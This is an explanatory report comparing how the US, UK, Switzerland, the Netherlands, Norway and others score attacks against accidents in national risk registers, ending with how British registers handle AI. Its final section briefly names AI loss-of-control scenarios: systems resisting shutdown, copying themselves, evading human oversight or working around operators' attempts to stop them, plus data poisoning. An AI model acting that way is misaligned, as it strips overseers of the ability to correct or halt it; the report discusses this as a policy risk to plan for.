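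For most accidents and natural hazards, analysts counted past events. Records of fatal dam failures from 1960 to 2009 gave a best estimate of 0.54 a year, or about 27 in 50 years. Nuclear accidents were too rare to count this way, so analysts used estimates of reactor core damage from power companies' licence applications. These gave about 0.0093 accidents a year across the country, or one every 108 years.

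Analysts used expert judgement for some natural hazards as well. They had no simple count of foot-and-mouth disease outbreaks, for example, so health experts in DHS supplied a range. The project team chose a best estimate from that range of one outbreak every ten years.

The frequency estimates for attacks came mainly from expert judgement. Analysts took the frequencies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks from an earlier DHS terrorism assessment, and those of bombings and attacks with aircraft from another. No suitable estimates existed for cyber attacks and armed assaults, so in July 2011 the SNRA team asked intelligence and security officials to provide them.

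The cyber experts met for half a day to agree on what they were estimating. Some of the agencies then filled in a form, which the whole group considered. They first judged whether attacks would succeed more or less often than once a year. For rarer attacks, they chose among yearly chances of 50%, 25%, 10%, and 1% or less. For more frequent ones, the options ranged from 1–10 a year to over 400. They gave separate answers for several targets, including banks, the power grid and dams. Analysts then combined the answers into a range.

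The experts considered attackers' intent and capability but, unlike British officials, did not assess them separately. This makes the estimates harder to examine, because two experts could choose the same frequency for opposite reasons. The lowest frequency option was also so broad that an attack expected once a century and one expected once in 10,000 years would get the same answer. A 1% yearly chance is about 2% over two years, so this option covers British likelihood scores of 1 and 2 and part of the band for 3.

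DHS gave a range as well as a best estimate for most events, but the ranges mean different things. For attacks, they reflect experts' uncertainty about the frequency. For dam failures, the range shows how much the yearly count varies. The lower figure, 0.17 a year, comes from the longest gap between failures, and the upper figure, 3, is the number in the worst year. If failures occur independently at a steady rate, 27 failures in 50 years support a much narrower 90% range for the average, about 0.38 to 0.74 a year. Anyone comparing the ranges for attacks and dam failures could conclude that DHS knew less about dam failures than it did.

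DHS aimed only to be accurate within a factor of ten, which was sensible given such evidence. It acknowledged that it had not modelled how terrorists would change their tactics in response to new defences, which is the main difficulty with assigning probabilities to attackers. The frequencies of all the attacks are secret, so outsiders can't compare the expected death toll from terrorism with that from pandemic influenza, which was higher than that of all the other natural hazards and accidents combined.

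### The National Research Council's advice

Officials designing the SNRA drew on the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010). Congress had asked the council, a scientific advisory body, to assess how well DHS analysed risk. The reviewers considered DHS's work on natural disasters mature but found other areas needed substantial improvement, according to Security Today's *Report Reviews DHS Approach To Risk Analysis* (2010).

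The difference came largely from the available evidence. The National Research Council explained that analysts can fit statistical models to past earthquakes or floods at the same site or similar ones, and can often add traces of disasters that predate measurements. They have much less data on terrorism. The council still advised DHS to treat risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence, provided that it recognised how complicated each term is for terrorism. It also urged DHS to build up its social science expertise.

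It allowed for assessments that cover both terrorism and natural disasters, but recommended against combining different kinds of harm into a single measure in them, because the science of risk could not yet support one. A single measure requires somebody to decide how many damaged homes equal one death, or how much public fear should count, and that choice could determine whether terrorism or hurricanes ranked higher.

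DHS followed this recommendation and reported separately on deaths, injuries and illness, economic loss, displacement, psychological distress and environmental damage. The British combine their seven marks for harm into one impact score. In the American results, hurricanes cause the greatest economic losses of the natural hazards and accidents, while pandemics cause the most deaths, so readers can decide whether economic losses or deaths matter more for their purpose.

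Measuring each kind of harm separately still leaves the problem of estimating likelihood. DHS multiplied each kind of harm by a yearly frequency, whether the frequency came from 50 years of dam failures or half a day of discussion. FEMA's documentation describes the numerical comparison of attacks with other hazards as a central goal and an accomplishment of the SNRA. Because the comparison is secret, few people can judge whether it was reliable enough to be useful.

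### The 2015 revision

FEMA kept the three classes in *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2015* (2015) but added hazards, including droughts, oil spills and a physical attack on the power grid. The "Technological/Accidental" class had become broad enough to include another addition, a sudden surge of migrants. The analysts explained in a footnote that the SNRA used this label for events that people cause unintentionally. Migration involves no failure of technology and is not really an accident, but the only other class for human actions required an adversary.

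The revision also weakened the link between an event's class and the evidence used to estimate its frequency. For armed assaults, a working draft of the *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015) used published FBI statistics, so analysts no longer needed to rely on experts' estimates. They still relied mainly on expert judgement for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. In practice, the method depended on whether analysts had enough cases to count, as they did for some kinds of attack.

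Cyber attacks moved the other way. In 2015 the analysts only described them in words, because they lacked the data for a numerical comparison.

Officials also tried to avoid the double counting that affects the UK's paired electricity entries. A power failure can be an emergency in itself or the result of a storm, so they made grid failure a "cross-cutting" hazard and left it out of the main comparison, where events were not supposed to overlap. The supporting analysis for the *2015 Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015) gives an average of 61.2 reported failures a year, excluding those caused by attacks and space weather, which the SNRA covered elsewhere. The main comparison therefore included attacks on the grid but not accidental failures, so it doesn't give hospitals or businesses the total chance of losing power.

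DHS was still looking for a way to compare unlike risks in 2016, when its policy office asked RAND, a research organisation, to develop a method for assessing natural and man-made threats and identifying the greatest. RAND published the method and summary sheets two years later (RAND, 2018). In 2019 FEMA published a national version of the assessment it asks states and cities to carry out, along with its methodology.

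### The National Risk Index and the 2025 order

FEMA's best-known public risk tool does not attempt this comparison. Despite its name, the National Risk Index covers only natural hazards, 18 of them, from avalanches to winter weather. For each county, FEMA estimates the expected annual loss by multiplying the value of what is exposed, the yearly frequency of the hazard and the share of the value that such an event usually destroys. If $1 billion of buildings stand in the way of a flood that comes once in 20 years and destroys 2% of their value, the expected loss is:

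$1 billion × 0.05 × 0.02 = $1 million a year

FEMA then adjusts the result for how vulnerable and resilient the community is. The method works because there are local records of how often natural hazards occur and how much damage they do. It does not cover terrorist attacks or industrial accidents, so a county with a low score may still be at risk from either.

President Trump called for something broader in an executive order on state and local preparedness, signed on 18 March 2025. He told his national security adviser to coordinate a National Risk Register that would identify and quantify "natural and malign risks" to the country's infrastructure and the people who use it. The results were to guide federal budgets, investment by states and companies, and the work of the intelligence agencies. The deadline was 240 days after the order, on 13 November 2025.

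The White House does not appear to have published a register by early December 2026, more than a year after that deadline. The order did not require publication, so officials may have produced one for internal use.

The order's two categories also don't clearly cover accidents such as a bridge collapse caused by an engineer's miscalculation, which is neither natural nor malign. If officials took the words literally, they would leave out the whole technological class. However, the drafters may have meant to cover every kind of hazard, and officials could read "natural" loosely enough to include accidents.

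### Four events that test the classes

The table shows where four kinds of event would fall. The last column uses the order's wording literally.

| Event | FEMA's guide | SNRA | 2025 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dam failure | Technological | Technological, if somebody dies | Neither, unless nature or an attacker causes it |
| Operator error | Technological | Technological, if it causes a listed accident | Neither |
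| Ransomware | Human-caused | Adversarial | Malign |
| Faulty software update | Technological | No entry of its own | Neither |

The Edenville Dam in Michigan collapsed in May 2020 after heavy rain. About 10,000 people had to leave their homes, but nobody died. Investigators found that loose sand in the embankment had suddenly lost its strength. The rain was natural and the weak embankment was technological, so an official could reasonably choose either class. The disaster would not have met the Strategic National Risk Assessment's threshold of one death for dam failures, but it would probably have met the threshold of $100 million in damage for floods. If a hacker had opened the gates of a sound dam, the flood would have counted as adversarial.

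Operator error fits the definition of a technological hazard only because FEMA includes accidents. In January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency management agency mistook a drill for a real attack and warned the whole state that a ballistic missile was on its way. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction. The alert system worked as designed and the employee meant to send the message, but the false alarm counts as an accident because the employee was not an adversary. The same message would have been a human-caused hazard if a malicious insider had sent it.

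Ransomware criminals, who encrypt a company's files and demand payment, are clearly adversaries, but they may not intend all the effects of their attacks. In May 2021 a criminal group attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carried nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, and some petrol stations ran dry. The attackers said they wanted money and had not meant to cause problems for society.

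Under FEMA's guide, the fuel shortage is still human-caused, because it resulted from an adversary's intentional actions. The SNRA's distinction between cyber attacks on data and on physical infrastructure is harder to apply. The criminals targeted data, for which the threshold was $1 billion, but the public suffered a physical shortage, for which the threshold was $100 million.

The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 is technological under FEMA's guide, because a system failed and nobody meant it to, but it would be human-caused under FEMA's online course. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated that the resulting outage cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion, more than five times the SNRA's threshold for a cyber attack on data. The SNRA has no entry for such an outage, because it counts only cyber events that a person causes intentionally and lists no software failures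 among the accidents. For the same reason, it would leave out an intrusion by an AI agent that nobody had told to break in.

The SNRA used an accident to show how much damage a cyber attack on data could do. In the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, automated trading briefly wiped about $1 trillion off American share prices within minutes. The crash would not have qualified for the SNRA's entry on such attacks, because nobody had intended it.

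## How other countries score deliberate and accidental events

Switzerland, the Netherlands and Norway each assess attacks and accidents in one national exercise, but they handle the likelihood of an attack differently. Swiss officials rate how plausible an attack is instead of how likely it is, and plot attacks on a separate diagram. Dutch analysts place attacks and accidents in the same five likelihood classes, but use different criteria for each to choose the class. Norwegian officials do not assign a likelihood to attacks.

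### Switzerland: plausibility instead of probability

Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection (FOCP) updates the national risk analysis about every five years. The 2025 edition covers 44 hazards, and FOCP's *National Risk Analysis Methodology* (2026) explains how experts score them. For each hazard, officials outline a significant, a major and an extreme scenario. They score only the major scenario, which is serious but still plausible, whereas the extreme one is barely conceivable in Switzerland.

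Between 6 and 25 experts attend each workshop. They write down most of their estimates alone, to avoid influencing one another. They then discuss the range, starting with the experts who gave the lowest and highest figures. If they can't agree on a value, the organisers take an average.

Suppose the experts are scoring a large power cut caused by a technical failure. They estimate how often such an event would happen, using models or records where these exist. If they settle on once in 50 years, the power cut falls in the second-highest of eight frequency classes and has about an 18% chance of happening within ten years. (FOCP gives 20% for this example, which is the yearly chance of 2% added up ten times.)

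Now suppose hackers cause the same power cut. The experts make no estimate of frequency. They rate the attack from 1 to 5 on each of two main indicators:

- *Intent and ability* combines current information about possible attackers with a record of similar attacks anywhere in the world, including foiled ones. For a cyber attack, only the National Cyber Security Centre rates the current information. For most other attacks, the Federal Intelligence Service does so.
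- *Feasibility* combines the technical difficulty of the attack, such as the equipment and knowledge it requires, with the operational difficulty, such as the people, money and preparation time.

The plausibility index is the average of these two scores. An attack that scores 4 for intent and ability and 3 for feasibility gets 3.5, which FOCP labels "quite plausible".

The two power cuts would get almost the same score for damage, because the experts convert twelve kinds of harm into Swiss francs. They count each death as CHF 7.4 million and each day that a person goes without an essential service, such as drinking water, as CHF 500. Electricity has a tenth of that weight. If a million people lost power for two days, the loss of supply would count as:

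2 million person-days × 0.1 × CHF 500 = CHF 100 million

Ten deaths would add CHF 74 million, regardless of the cause. But intent matters for a few kinds of harm. For example, a short, deliberate operation by foreign forces on Swiss soil counts as CHF 870 million for the violation of territory alone.

FOCP does not estimate the likelihood of attacks, because attackers adapt and there are too few cases for statistics. It cites Brown and Cox in support. Its *Risk matrix and hazard files* therefore has separate charts for malicious and non-malicious hazards. Readers can compare damage across the two charts, but FOCP warns them not to compare the frequency of non-malicious hazards with the plausibility of malicious ones.

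save.ch's *Civil protection* reprints an announcement of the results that named a prolonged power shortage and a pandemic as the country's two greatest risks and armed conflict as the most damaging scenario. The claim about damage is sound, but the claim about the greatest risks holds only for non-malicious hazards, because officials have no common measure for comparing the risk of a pandemic with that of a war.

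Swiss officials, unlike British ones, publish their rule for combining the ratings, so outsiders can see the weakness of averaging. An easy attack that nobody is known to want, rated 1 for intent and ability and 5 for feasibility, gets an index of 3. An attack rated 3 on both gets the same index, although the first may be much less likely.

Averaging the ratings is defensible for emergency planning. Intelligence agencies miss some plots, so an absence of warning signs is weak evidence that nobody intends an attack. Multiplying the ratings might give an easy attack a low score until it happened. Officials can still remove attacks they no longer find credible. They dropped an attack on trains carrying hazardous material from the 2025 edition because of the security measures now in place.

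A plausibility index is less useful for deciding how much to spend. Its ratings don't cover a set period, and an attack rated 4 is not necessarily twice as likely as one rated 2, so officials can't use it to work out what a security measure is worth.

For FOCP's final review, one group of experts compared all the attacks together with accidents involving nuclear, biological and chemical substances, because the expertise overlaps. This lets specialists in attacks and in accidents challenge each other, even though their scores end up on different charts. Another group considered solar storms alongside technical failures, since both damage infrastructure. Each group could move a score by no more than one step.

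### The Netherlands: shared classes, different criteria

A network of research institutes and government bodies, including both intelligence services, produces the Dutch assessment. Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid's *Leidraad risicobeoordeling Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022) sets out the method for the experts who score the scenarios. Its five likelihood classes cover the next five years for both accidents and attacks.

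| Class | Accident: chance in five years | Attack: what the experts must find |
|---|---|---|
| A, very unlikely | under 0.05% | No concrete indications, and not conceivable |
| B, unlikely | 0.05–0.5% | No concrete indications, but somewhat conceivable |
| C, somewhat likely | 0.5–5% | No concrete indications, but conceivable |
| D, likely | 5–50% | Very conceivable, with some indications that it will happen |
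| E, very likely | 50–100% | Concrete indications that it could be carried out |

The experts score the chance of any event of the same type and severity, so that a very detailed scenario does not get an artificially low score. For example, they would score the chance of a certain type of terrorist group murdering any well-known Dutch person, without specifying the victim or place.

In the Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid's *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022), which covers more than 60 scenarios, experts put both wildfires and hybrid operations in class E. In a hybrid operation, a state combines tools such as disinformation and cyber attacks but stops short of armed conflict.

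To score an accidental or natural event such as a wildfire, the experts list the events that could lead to it, arrange them in a tree if possible, and collect records and model results. They adjust these for changes such as new safety measures, then choose a best estimate with upper and lower bounds. Class E means they estimate at least a 50% chance of such a wildfire within five years.

For hybrid operations, the experts judge how conceivable the scenario is and whether there are signs of it, then move it up one class if the target is highly vulnerable or down if the target is well protected. They could therefore have reached class E without using a percentage, either through concrete indications and average vulnerability or through weaker indications and high vulnerability.

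The experts use the same procedure and labels for all scenarios, so the network says that its risks are comparable, but the evidence for a class is quite different for attacks and accidents. A "conceivable" attack shares class C with accidents that have a 0.5–5% chance, although people can easily conceive of attacks that are far less likely. At the top of the scale, concrete evidence of a plot would suggest class E even if the attack had little chance of success because police were about to arrest the plotters.

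The adjustment for vulnerability is also very large. Each class for accidents is about ten times as likely as the one below, so moving an attack by one class implies a tenfold change. For example, the experts might find an attack on a chemical plant conceivable but have no sign of one. If the plant has several uncontrolled entrances and no cameras, it might count as highly vulnerable, which would put the attack in class D. If it has a single guarded entrance and good surveillance, the attack would be in class B. Those classes differ by a factor of 100 on the accident scale, and better security of this kind is unlikely to reduce the likelihood of an attack that much.

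Motive can raise the impact score too. One Dutch criterion measures unwanted access to computer systems, whether it results from an attack, a technical fault or human error. If an attacker has an ideological or geopolitical aim, the experts raise the impact by one class, even if the attacker never uses the access. They count any disruption separately.

The Dutch method has a rule for dangers that build up slowly, which the network calls creeping threats. The experts use the accident criteria if the danger is mainly unintentional, such as extreme heat and drought, and the attack criteria if it is mainly deliberate, such as producer countries exploiting a shortage of raw materials. The rule has had little use, because in 2022 the experts described creeping threats only in words. They must also decide whether each danger is mainly deliberate or unintentional, so one with mixed or unclear causes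 could be placed under either set of criteria.

Using five years for both kinds of risk avoids the British mismatch between two years and five. But judgements about attackers can soon go out of date. Dutch experts held their sessions in January and February 2022, and Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February. The Dutch government had to add an assessment of the war's effects before using the results in its security strategy. Its *Internationale veiligheidsstrategie 2026-2030* (2026), sent to parliament in June, confirms that the 2022 assessment is still part of the government-wide framework. The national counterterrorism coordinator publishes more frequent assessments of the terrorist threat, so officials do not depend on the 2022 classes alone.

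### Norway: no likelihood for attacks

Norway's Directorate for Civil Protection (DSB) covered 25 crisis scenarios in the 2019 edition of its analysis and set out the method in *Risk Analysis at a Societal Level* (2019). DSB had previously sorted scenarios into natural events, major accidents and intentional acts, but dropped these groups because the same emergency can start in several ways and have much the same consequences. A forest fire, for example, can be started by lightning, sparks from a goods train or arson.

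One of the natural scenarios is a landslide in Trondheim, part of which is built on quick clay that can suddenly turn liquid. Officials estimate a 4% chance of this landslide in 100 years, which they class as "very low". They also estimate a 35% chance over the same period, classed as "low", that a serious quick clay landslide will hit at least one of ten densely populated areas at risk, including the one in Trondheim. Over five years, the two chances are about 0.2% and 2%.

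The second figure is more useful for national planning, but DSB warns that a landslide elsewhere might not do the same damage. British officials make a similar choice when they decide how broadly to define a scenario. DSB publishes both figures, so readers can see how much the choice matters.

DSB uses a 100-year period because it gives larger percentages, which are easier to understand. The percentages still describe today's conditions and are not forecasts for the next century. The lowest band covers everything under 10%, so events expected once in 1,000 years and once in a million years are both rated "very low".

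Officials score a terrorist attack only for its consequences, in ten categories with up to 16 points each. The attacks of 22 July 2011 in Oslo and on the island of Utøya killed 77 people. On DSB's scale, that number of deaths is "moderate" and scores 4 points. An attack may score higher than an accident for its social and psychological effects, because DSB assumes that people react more strongly to deliberate harm.

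DSB says it leaves out the likelihood of intentional acts mainly because it can change faster than that of other events. This is a good argument against putting attacks on a 100-year scale. If the chance of an attack were 2% a year, DSB's conversion would turn it into 87% over a century, which few people would read as a description of the present. But it is a weaker argument against making any estimate, since officials could use a shorter period, as the British do.

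Leaving out attacks also brings back the division DSB tried to remove, because officials estimating the likelihood of a forest fire have to decide whether to count arson.

### The Norwegian dispute over probability

Norwegian specialists have argued for years, partly in the press, about how to assess the risk of intentional acts, and two national standards reflect the main positions. NS 5814, the general standard for risk assessment, treats risk as a combination of probability and consequence. NS 5832, published in 2014 for intentional acts, uses three factors: the value of what needs protection, the threat to it, and its vulnerability to that threat. It does not require an estimate of probability.

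The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment examined the competing methods on behalf of the agency that manages the armed forces' property. Its report, *Tilnærminger til risikovurderinger for tilsiktede uønskede handlinger* (Busmundrud, Maal and colleagues, 2015), surveys Norwegian and international standards, and DSB lists it among the sources for its own method.

The three factors are easiest to justify for a single site. The manager of a military base can work out which buildings matter most, who might attack them and where the fence is weak, but can do little more than guess the probability of an attack on the base.

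The three factors are less helpful when officials must choose between sites or dangers. If two bases are equally valuable and vulnerable, and there is money to protect only one, officials should protect the one more likely to be attacked. The threat rating therefore helps only if it reflects likelihood. The specialists disagree more about whether to state likelihood as a number than about whether it matters. A stated number can be wrong, but other experts can challenge it more easily than a rating of "high" that leaves the likelihood unstated.

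Norway's government assesses the likelihood of attacks in other documents. According to the Norwegian government (2025), the intelligence service reports each year on foreign threats, and the police security service, PST, reports on terrorism, espionage and threats to public officials. The National Security Authority (NSM) covers how to protect against these threats, most recently in *Risiko 2026* (2026). PST expresses its judgements in standard probability terms, much as British intelligence analysts do. DSB's *Analyser av krisescenarioer 2019* (2019) explains that DSB's analyses look further ahead than these yearly reports. A Norwegian planner who wants both the likelihood and the consequences of an attack has to combine documents with different authors, periods and definitions.

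### Countries without a public all-risk register

Australia separates attacks from disasters further, and has no public national register that scores both. Emergency managers assess disasters under national guidelines, while ASIO, the domestic security agency, sets the terrorism threat level. In August 2024 ASIO raised the level to "probable", which it defined as a more than 50% chance of an attack or attack planning in Australia within twelve months.

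That states the probability of terrorism more clearly than most registers do, but it covers a much broader event than a register's severe scenario, because it includes small attacks and attacks that are only planned.

New Zealand's government has a classified national risk register that covers both natural hazards and security threats. Officials may therefore be able to compare attacks with accidents, but outsiders can't check how they do it. The public can read general descriptions of the main risks and a yearly threat assessment from the Security Intelligence Service. Canada's first National Risk Profile, published in 2023, started with earthquakes, wildfires and floods and left out attacks.

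Separate assessments let intelligence agencies protect their sources and update a threat level within days without reopening the estimates for floods. But nobody outside government can work out the total chance of a disruption that either an attack or an accident could cause, such as a long power cut.

### The OECD and the European Union

*National Risk Assessments*, a 2018 study by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, compared the assessments of 20 member countries. It focused on how governments organise the assessments and use the results. It did not create a common scale, so readers still can't look up the equivalent of one country's likelihood score in another. The OECD had already recommended in 2014 that governments consider all hazards and threats together.

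European Union members must assess their disaster risks and send the European Commission a summary every three years. In October 2024, after reviewing Europe's preparedness at the Commission's request, former Finnish president Sauli Niinistö recommended a comprehensive risk assessment for the whole EU. The Commission adopted the idea in its Preparedness Union Strategy of March 2025 and promised the first joint assessment of risks and threats for 2026.

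National results cannot simply be merged into a joint assessment, even if every country sends its full scores, because a Dutch class C for a "conceivable" attack has no agreed equivalent in a country that uses percentages. The Commission could ask all members to score a few shared scenarios again by one method, or it could compare only the consequences, which are easier to put on a common scale. The Commission would also need governments to share intelligence that many of them withhold from their own citizens.

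### The designs compared

The table covers the national assessments described so far, with the American one as it stood in 2011.

| Country | Period | Measure for accidents | Measure for attacks | Display | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Five years for accidents, two for attacks | Percentage | Percentage | One matrix | Public, with sensitive attacks averaged |
| United States | Three to five years | Events a year | Events a year | One comparison | Summary public, attack frequencies secret |
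| Switzerland | None fixed | Years between events | Plausibility from 1 to 5 | Two diagrams | Public, including the method |
| Netherlands | Five years | Percentage class | Class based on indications and vulnerability | One diagram | Public, including the method |
| Norway | 100 years, under today's conditions | Percentage | None | Attacks scored only for consequences | Public, including the method |
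| Australia | Twelve months for terrorism | No national score | Terrorism threat level | Separate assessments | Threat level public |
| New Zealand | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Register classified |

Suppose a minister can afford either better maintenance of the power grid or stronger defences against hackers. British and American officials can compare the likelihoods of a breakdown and an attack directly, but they have to defend numbers for which they have little evidence. Dutch officials can make the same comparison only if "conceivable" and "very conceivable" match the percentages beside them, and the definitions do not establish that they do.

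Swiss officials could tell the minister why they consider the attack plausible, but not whether it is more likely than the breakdown. The Norwegian directorate could compare the damage from the two events, but the minister would have to ask the security services how likely the attack was.

A government could combine parts of these designs by publishing separate ratings for intent, ability and feasibility, as the Swiss largely do, and then giving a wide percentage range for the likelihood of an attack over a short period. The ratings would show how officials reached the estimate, and the percentages would allow a rough comparison with accidents. Officials would probably still have to keep both secret for the most sensitive attacks.

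## Where AI appears in national registers

The UK's 2023 and 2025 registers have no entry for AI failure or loss of control, and the 2026 edition doesn't appear to have one either. Officials list AI among the country's chronic risks and treat it as something that makes attacks easier. They have written loss-of-control scenarios, but for a separate register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

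### The 2023 and 2025 editions

AI first appeared in the UK's register in August 2023, according to the technology news outlet Tech Monitor (2023). The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023) includes a short passage on AI as one of four examples of chronic risks, alongside climate change, antimicrobial resistance and organised crime. It describes all four as risks "previously found in the NRR", which seems to have been a mistake in AI's case.

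The register said that advances in AI had implications "spanning chronic and acute risks", but both of its examples were slow-moving harms. AI might increase harmful misinformation and disinformation, or make the economy less competitive if the country handled it badly. The register did not describe any emergency that AI could cause, so planners had no scenario to rehearse. Most of the passage was about policy, including a summit on AI safety and a promise to set up a central team to identify and monitor AI risks.

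Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complained that AI was "barely mentioned" and that ministers did not know what to do about it. He wanted the prime minister to set up an AI sub-committee of the National Security Council, Tech Monitor reported. Three years later, Jones, by then a minister, presented the 2026 edition to Parliament.

In the 2025 edition, the UK government repeated the sentence about chronic and acute risks almost word for word. It also added a table of 26 chronic risks, which lists AI as one of five under technology and cybersecurity. The assessment behind the table was still classified.

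As a chronic risk, AI had no worst-case scenario, likelihood score or place on the matrix. It could still affect the scores of other risks, such as cyber attacks.

### The Chronic Risks Analysis

In July 2025, the UK Government published its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, produced by the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science. It has chapters on 25 of the 26 chronic risks. Officials left out end-to-end encryption, which they were still reviewing.

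The four-page chapter on AI focuses on frontier AI, highly capable models that can perform a wide range of tasks. Officials warn that biased training data could lead to unfair decisions, and that criminals and hostile states could use AI for fraud, disinformation and cyber attacks. Automation could eliminate jobs and reduce tax revenue, and a few companies with enough data and computing power could dominate the market. The chapter also covers data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful data to distort a model's outputs.

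Its closest reference to loss of control is a remark that AI may advance faster than safety measures. It contains nothing about a system that resists being shut down or copies itself to other computers. Under "longer-term uncertainties", officials discuss jobs and an arms race between countries, which could make it harder to agree on how to manage misuse.

A diagram at the end of the chapter links AI to seven other risks. Only two of them are acute, and both are deliberate attacks by people. In one, somebody uses AI to carry out a more sophisticated cyber attack. In the other, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, somebody uses frontier AI to design a bioweapon.

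Officials could have linked AI to an accident as well. In the chapter on digital platforms, they linked the country's growing reliance on platforms to a risk that the register counts as non-malicious, a technological failure in the networks that process payments and trades. A faulty AI model could plausibly cause the same failure. The diagrams show only example connections, so officials may have omitted AI accidents without ruling them out. But a planner who relied on the AI chapter would prepare only for attacks.

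### Why the chronic method gives no score

To score likelihood, officials need an event, such as a flood, that either happens or doesn't within a set period. Biased decisions by software are already happening, so it makes little sense to ask for the chance that they will occur at least once in the next five years. Officials want to know how far such a problem will go, which depends on future laws, what companies build and how people respond. The UK Government says that the "systemic and enduring nature" of chronic risks makes the usual probabilistic assessments less effective.

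Officials first gathered published evidence and asked experts from government and universities to challenge it. They then explored how each risk might develop, using existing government scenarios or, where there were none, ideas from workshops. Finally, they mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another.

The analysis includes a similar exercise for companies and other organisations. A group picks several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and writes short scenarios that combine them. In the government's example, criminals use AI to design ransomware, attacks become more frequent and severe, and many firms can't defend themselves because too few people have the skills.

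The group then chooses one scenario and draws a *futures wheel*, three rings around the scenario. The inner ring lists the direct consequences after two to three years, the middle ring their consequences after three to five years, and the outer ring what might follow over five to twenty years. For the ransomware scenario, a group might write that small firms close, then that insurers stop covering cyber attacks, and finally that the state takes over the defence of whole industries. The group then works out what it would need to change and picks its three most important measures.

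Nobody in the group estimates a probability, and it would be hard to work one out afterwards. The government suggests starting with a discussion in which "nothing is rejected as too improbable", and advises groups to keep the most challenging scenario because they will learn the most from it. The scenario they keep could have a 20% chance of happening within five years, which would score 4 in the register, or a 0.02% chance, which would score 1.

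The exercise can help a company find dangers it has overlooked, but a minister can't use it to decide whether the next million pounds would do more good spent on AI or on flood defences.

However, a chronic risk can include sudden events that officials can score. Climate change is chronic, yet the register has likelihood scores for the floods and heatwaves it makes worse. Officials could likewise leave the gradual loss of jobs to AI in the Chronic Risks Analysis and write a worst-case scenario for a particular emergency, such as an AI agent disabling computers across the health service. They might have little evidence of how likely that is, but the same is true of some attacks they already score.

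### The 2026 edition

AI was more prominent when the new register appeared in July 2026, mainly because of cyber attacks. The Cabinet Office linked the new entries for attacks on data infrastructure, water and police systems to the rapid spread of more sophisticated AI. In its guide to the register, the UK government explains that AI can automate cyber attacks, which makes them faster and more efficient and lets less skilled people carry them out.

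Officials can easily account for AI in an attack's score by raising their estimate of the attackers' capability. Suppose a severe attack had a 4% chance of happening within two years, and AI raised that to 6%. The score would rise from 3 to 4, but readers might not be able to tell how much of the increase was due to AI.

The guide also connects AI to accidental failures, though less directly. It says that advances in technology and AI have made people reliant on vulnerable systems, and that the new entry for "digital resilience failure" reflects this. A faulty AI system could presumably cause such a failure, but officials based the entry on the CrowdStrike outage, which staff could fix by deleting a file. Lessons from that outage would be of limited use against an AI system that kept working around its operators' attempts to stop it.

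Departments must also consider AI when they show how chronic risks contribute to acute ones. For example, the department responsible for the water entries should consider hackers who use AI, and could also consider an AI controller making a dangerous mistake at a treatment works. This requirement helps less with an AI emergency unlike anything on the list, because no department is responsible for such an emergency.

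Neither the announcement nor the guide mentions an entry for AI failure or loss of control, and the number of new entries leaves little room for one. The Cabinet Office counts seven new risks, but the two documents together name eight:

- interference in the democratic process
- cyber attacks on data infrastructure, on water infrastructure and on police systems
- accidental disruption to data infrastructure
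- digital resilience failure
- disruption to the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the national gas transmission network

Officials may have counted one of these as a variant of an older risk. The matrix's numbering is further evidence that it has no AI entry. The 2026 matrix has 65 numbered risks, three more than in 2025. That difference is accounted for by four of the additions, all non-malicious, which seem to have their own numbers, and by an attack on a partner outside NATO, which seems to have lost its number.

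The classified assessment could still contain an AI entry, because the government leaves some highly sensitive risks out of the public version.

### The science department's AI risk register

In February 2026, an MP asked whether the next edition of the register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis (2026) made no commitment in his written answer of 25 February, *Artificial Intelligence*. He said the government keeps every risk in the register under review and that the Chronic Risks Analysis already covers AI. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has its own AI risk register, which covers risks to national security, defence, the economy and society, and includes loss-of-control scenarios.

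The department does not appear to have published this register, so outsiders can't tell what happens in the scenarios, whether officials have estimated their likelihood, or what period any estimate covers. They also can't tell whether the department treats loss of control as malicious, non-malicious or a separate kind of risk.

Jarvis did not name the team that keeps the register, but it is probably the department's Central AI Risk Function, which grew out of the promise mentioned in the 2023 edition. In February 2024 the government said it would consult on an AI risk register covering the whole economy.

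Officials regularly report the department's national security risks to its senior leaders, and its audit and risk committee then examines them (Narayan, 2025, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*). The AI risk register may go through the same process. That would bring loss of control to the attention of senior officials in one department, but it would not put the risk on the same scale as a pandemic or a blackout. Local resilience forums can use the NSRA, but Jarvis did not say whether they have access to the AI register.

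About a week after Jarvis's answer, Narayan (2026) said in another written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the government was preparing for the possibility of very rapid progress in AI, with transformative effects on society and national security. The Chronic Risks Analysis is poorly suited to that possibility. The UK Government calls it a snapshot and plans to publish the next one before the end of this Parliament, which could be as late as 2029. Officials update the NSRA several times a year, so they may revise their estimates for floods more often than their published assessment of AI. They may update the department's AI register more often too, but have not said so.

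By October 2026, ministers were describing loss of control as a possible emergency. The head of MI5, the domestic security agency, had done so a year earlier. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes loss of control as autonomous AI systems evading human oversight. The government plans to explore whether it can strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from this risk.

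The National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, are also working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office warns that a major incident of this kind could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are set up to handle. Such an incident would meet the register's definition of an acute risk.

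The government also wants to find ways to identify and report near misses. Officials could eventually use these reports to estimate likelihood, much as they use blackouts abroad to assess the chance of one in Britain. They would also need to know how often a near miss turns into a disaster.

The table shows how AI appears in each British document.

| Document | Main treatment of AI | Loss of control |
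|---|---|---|
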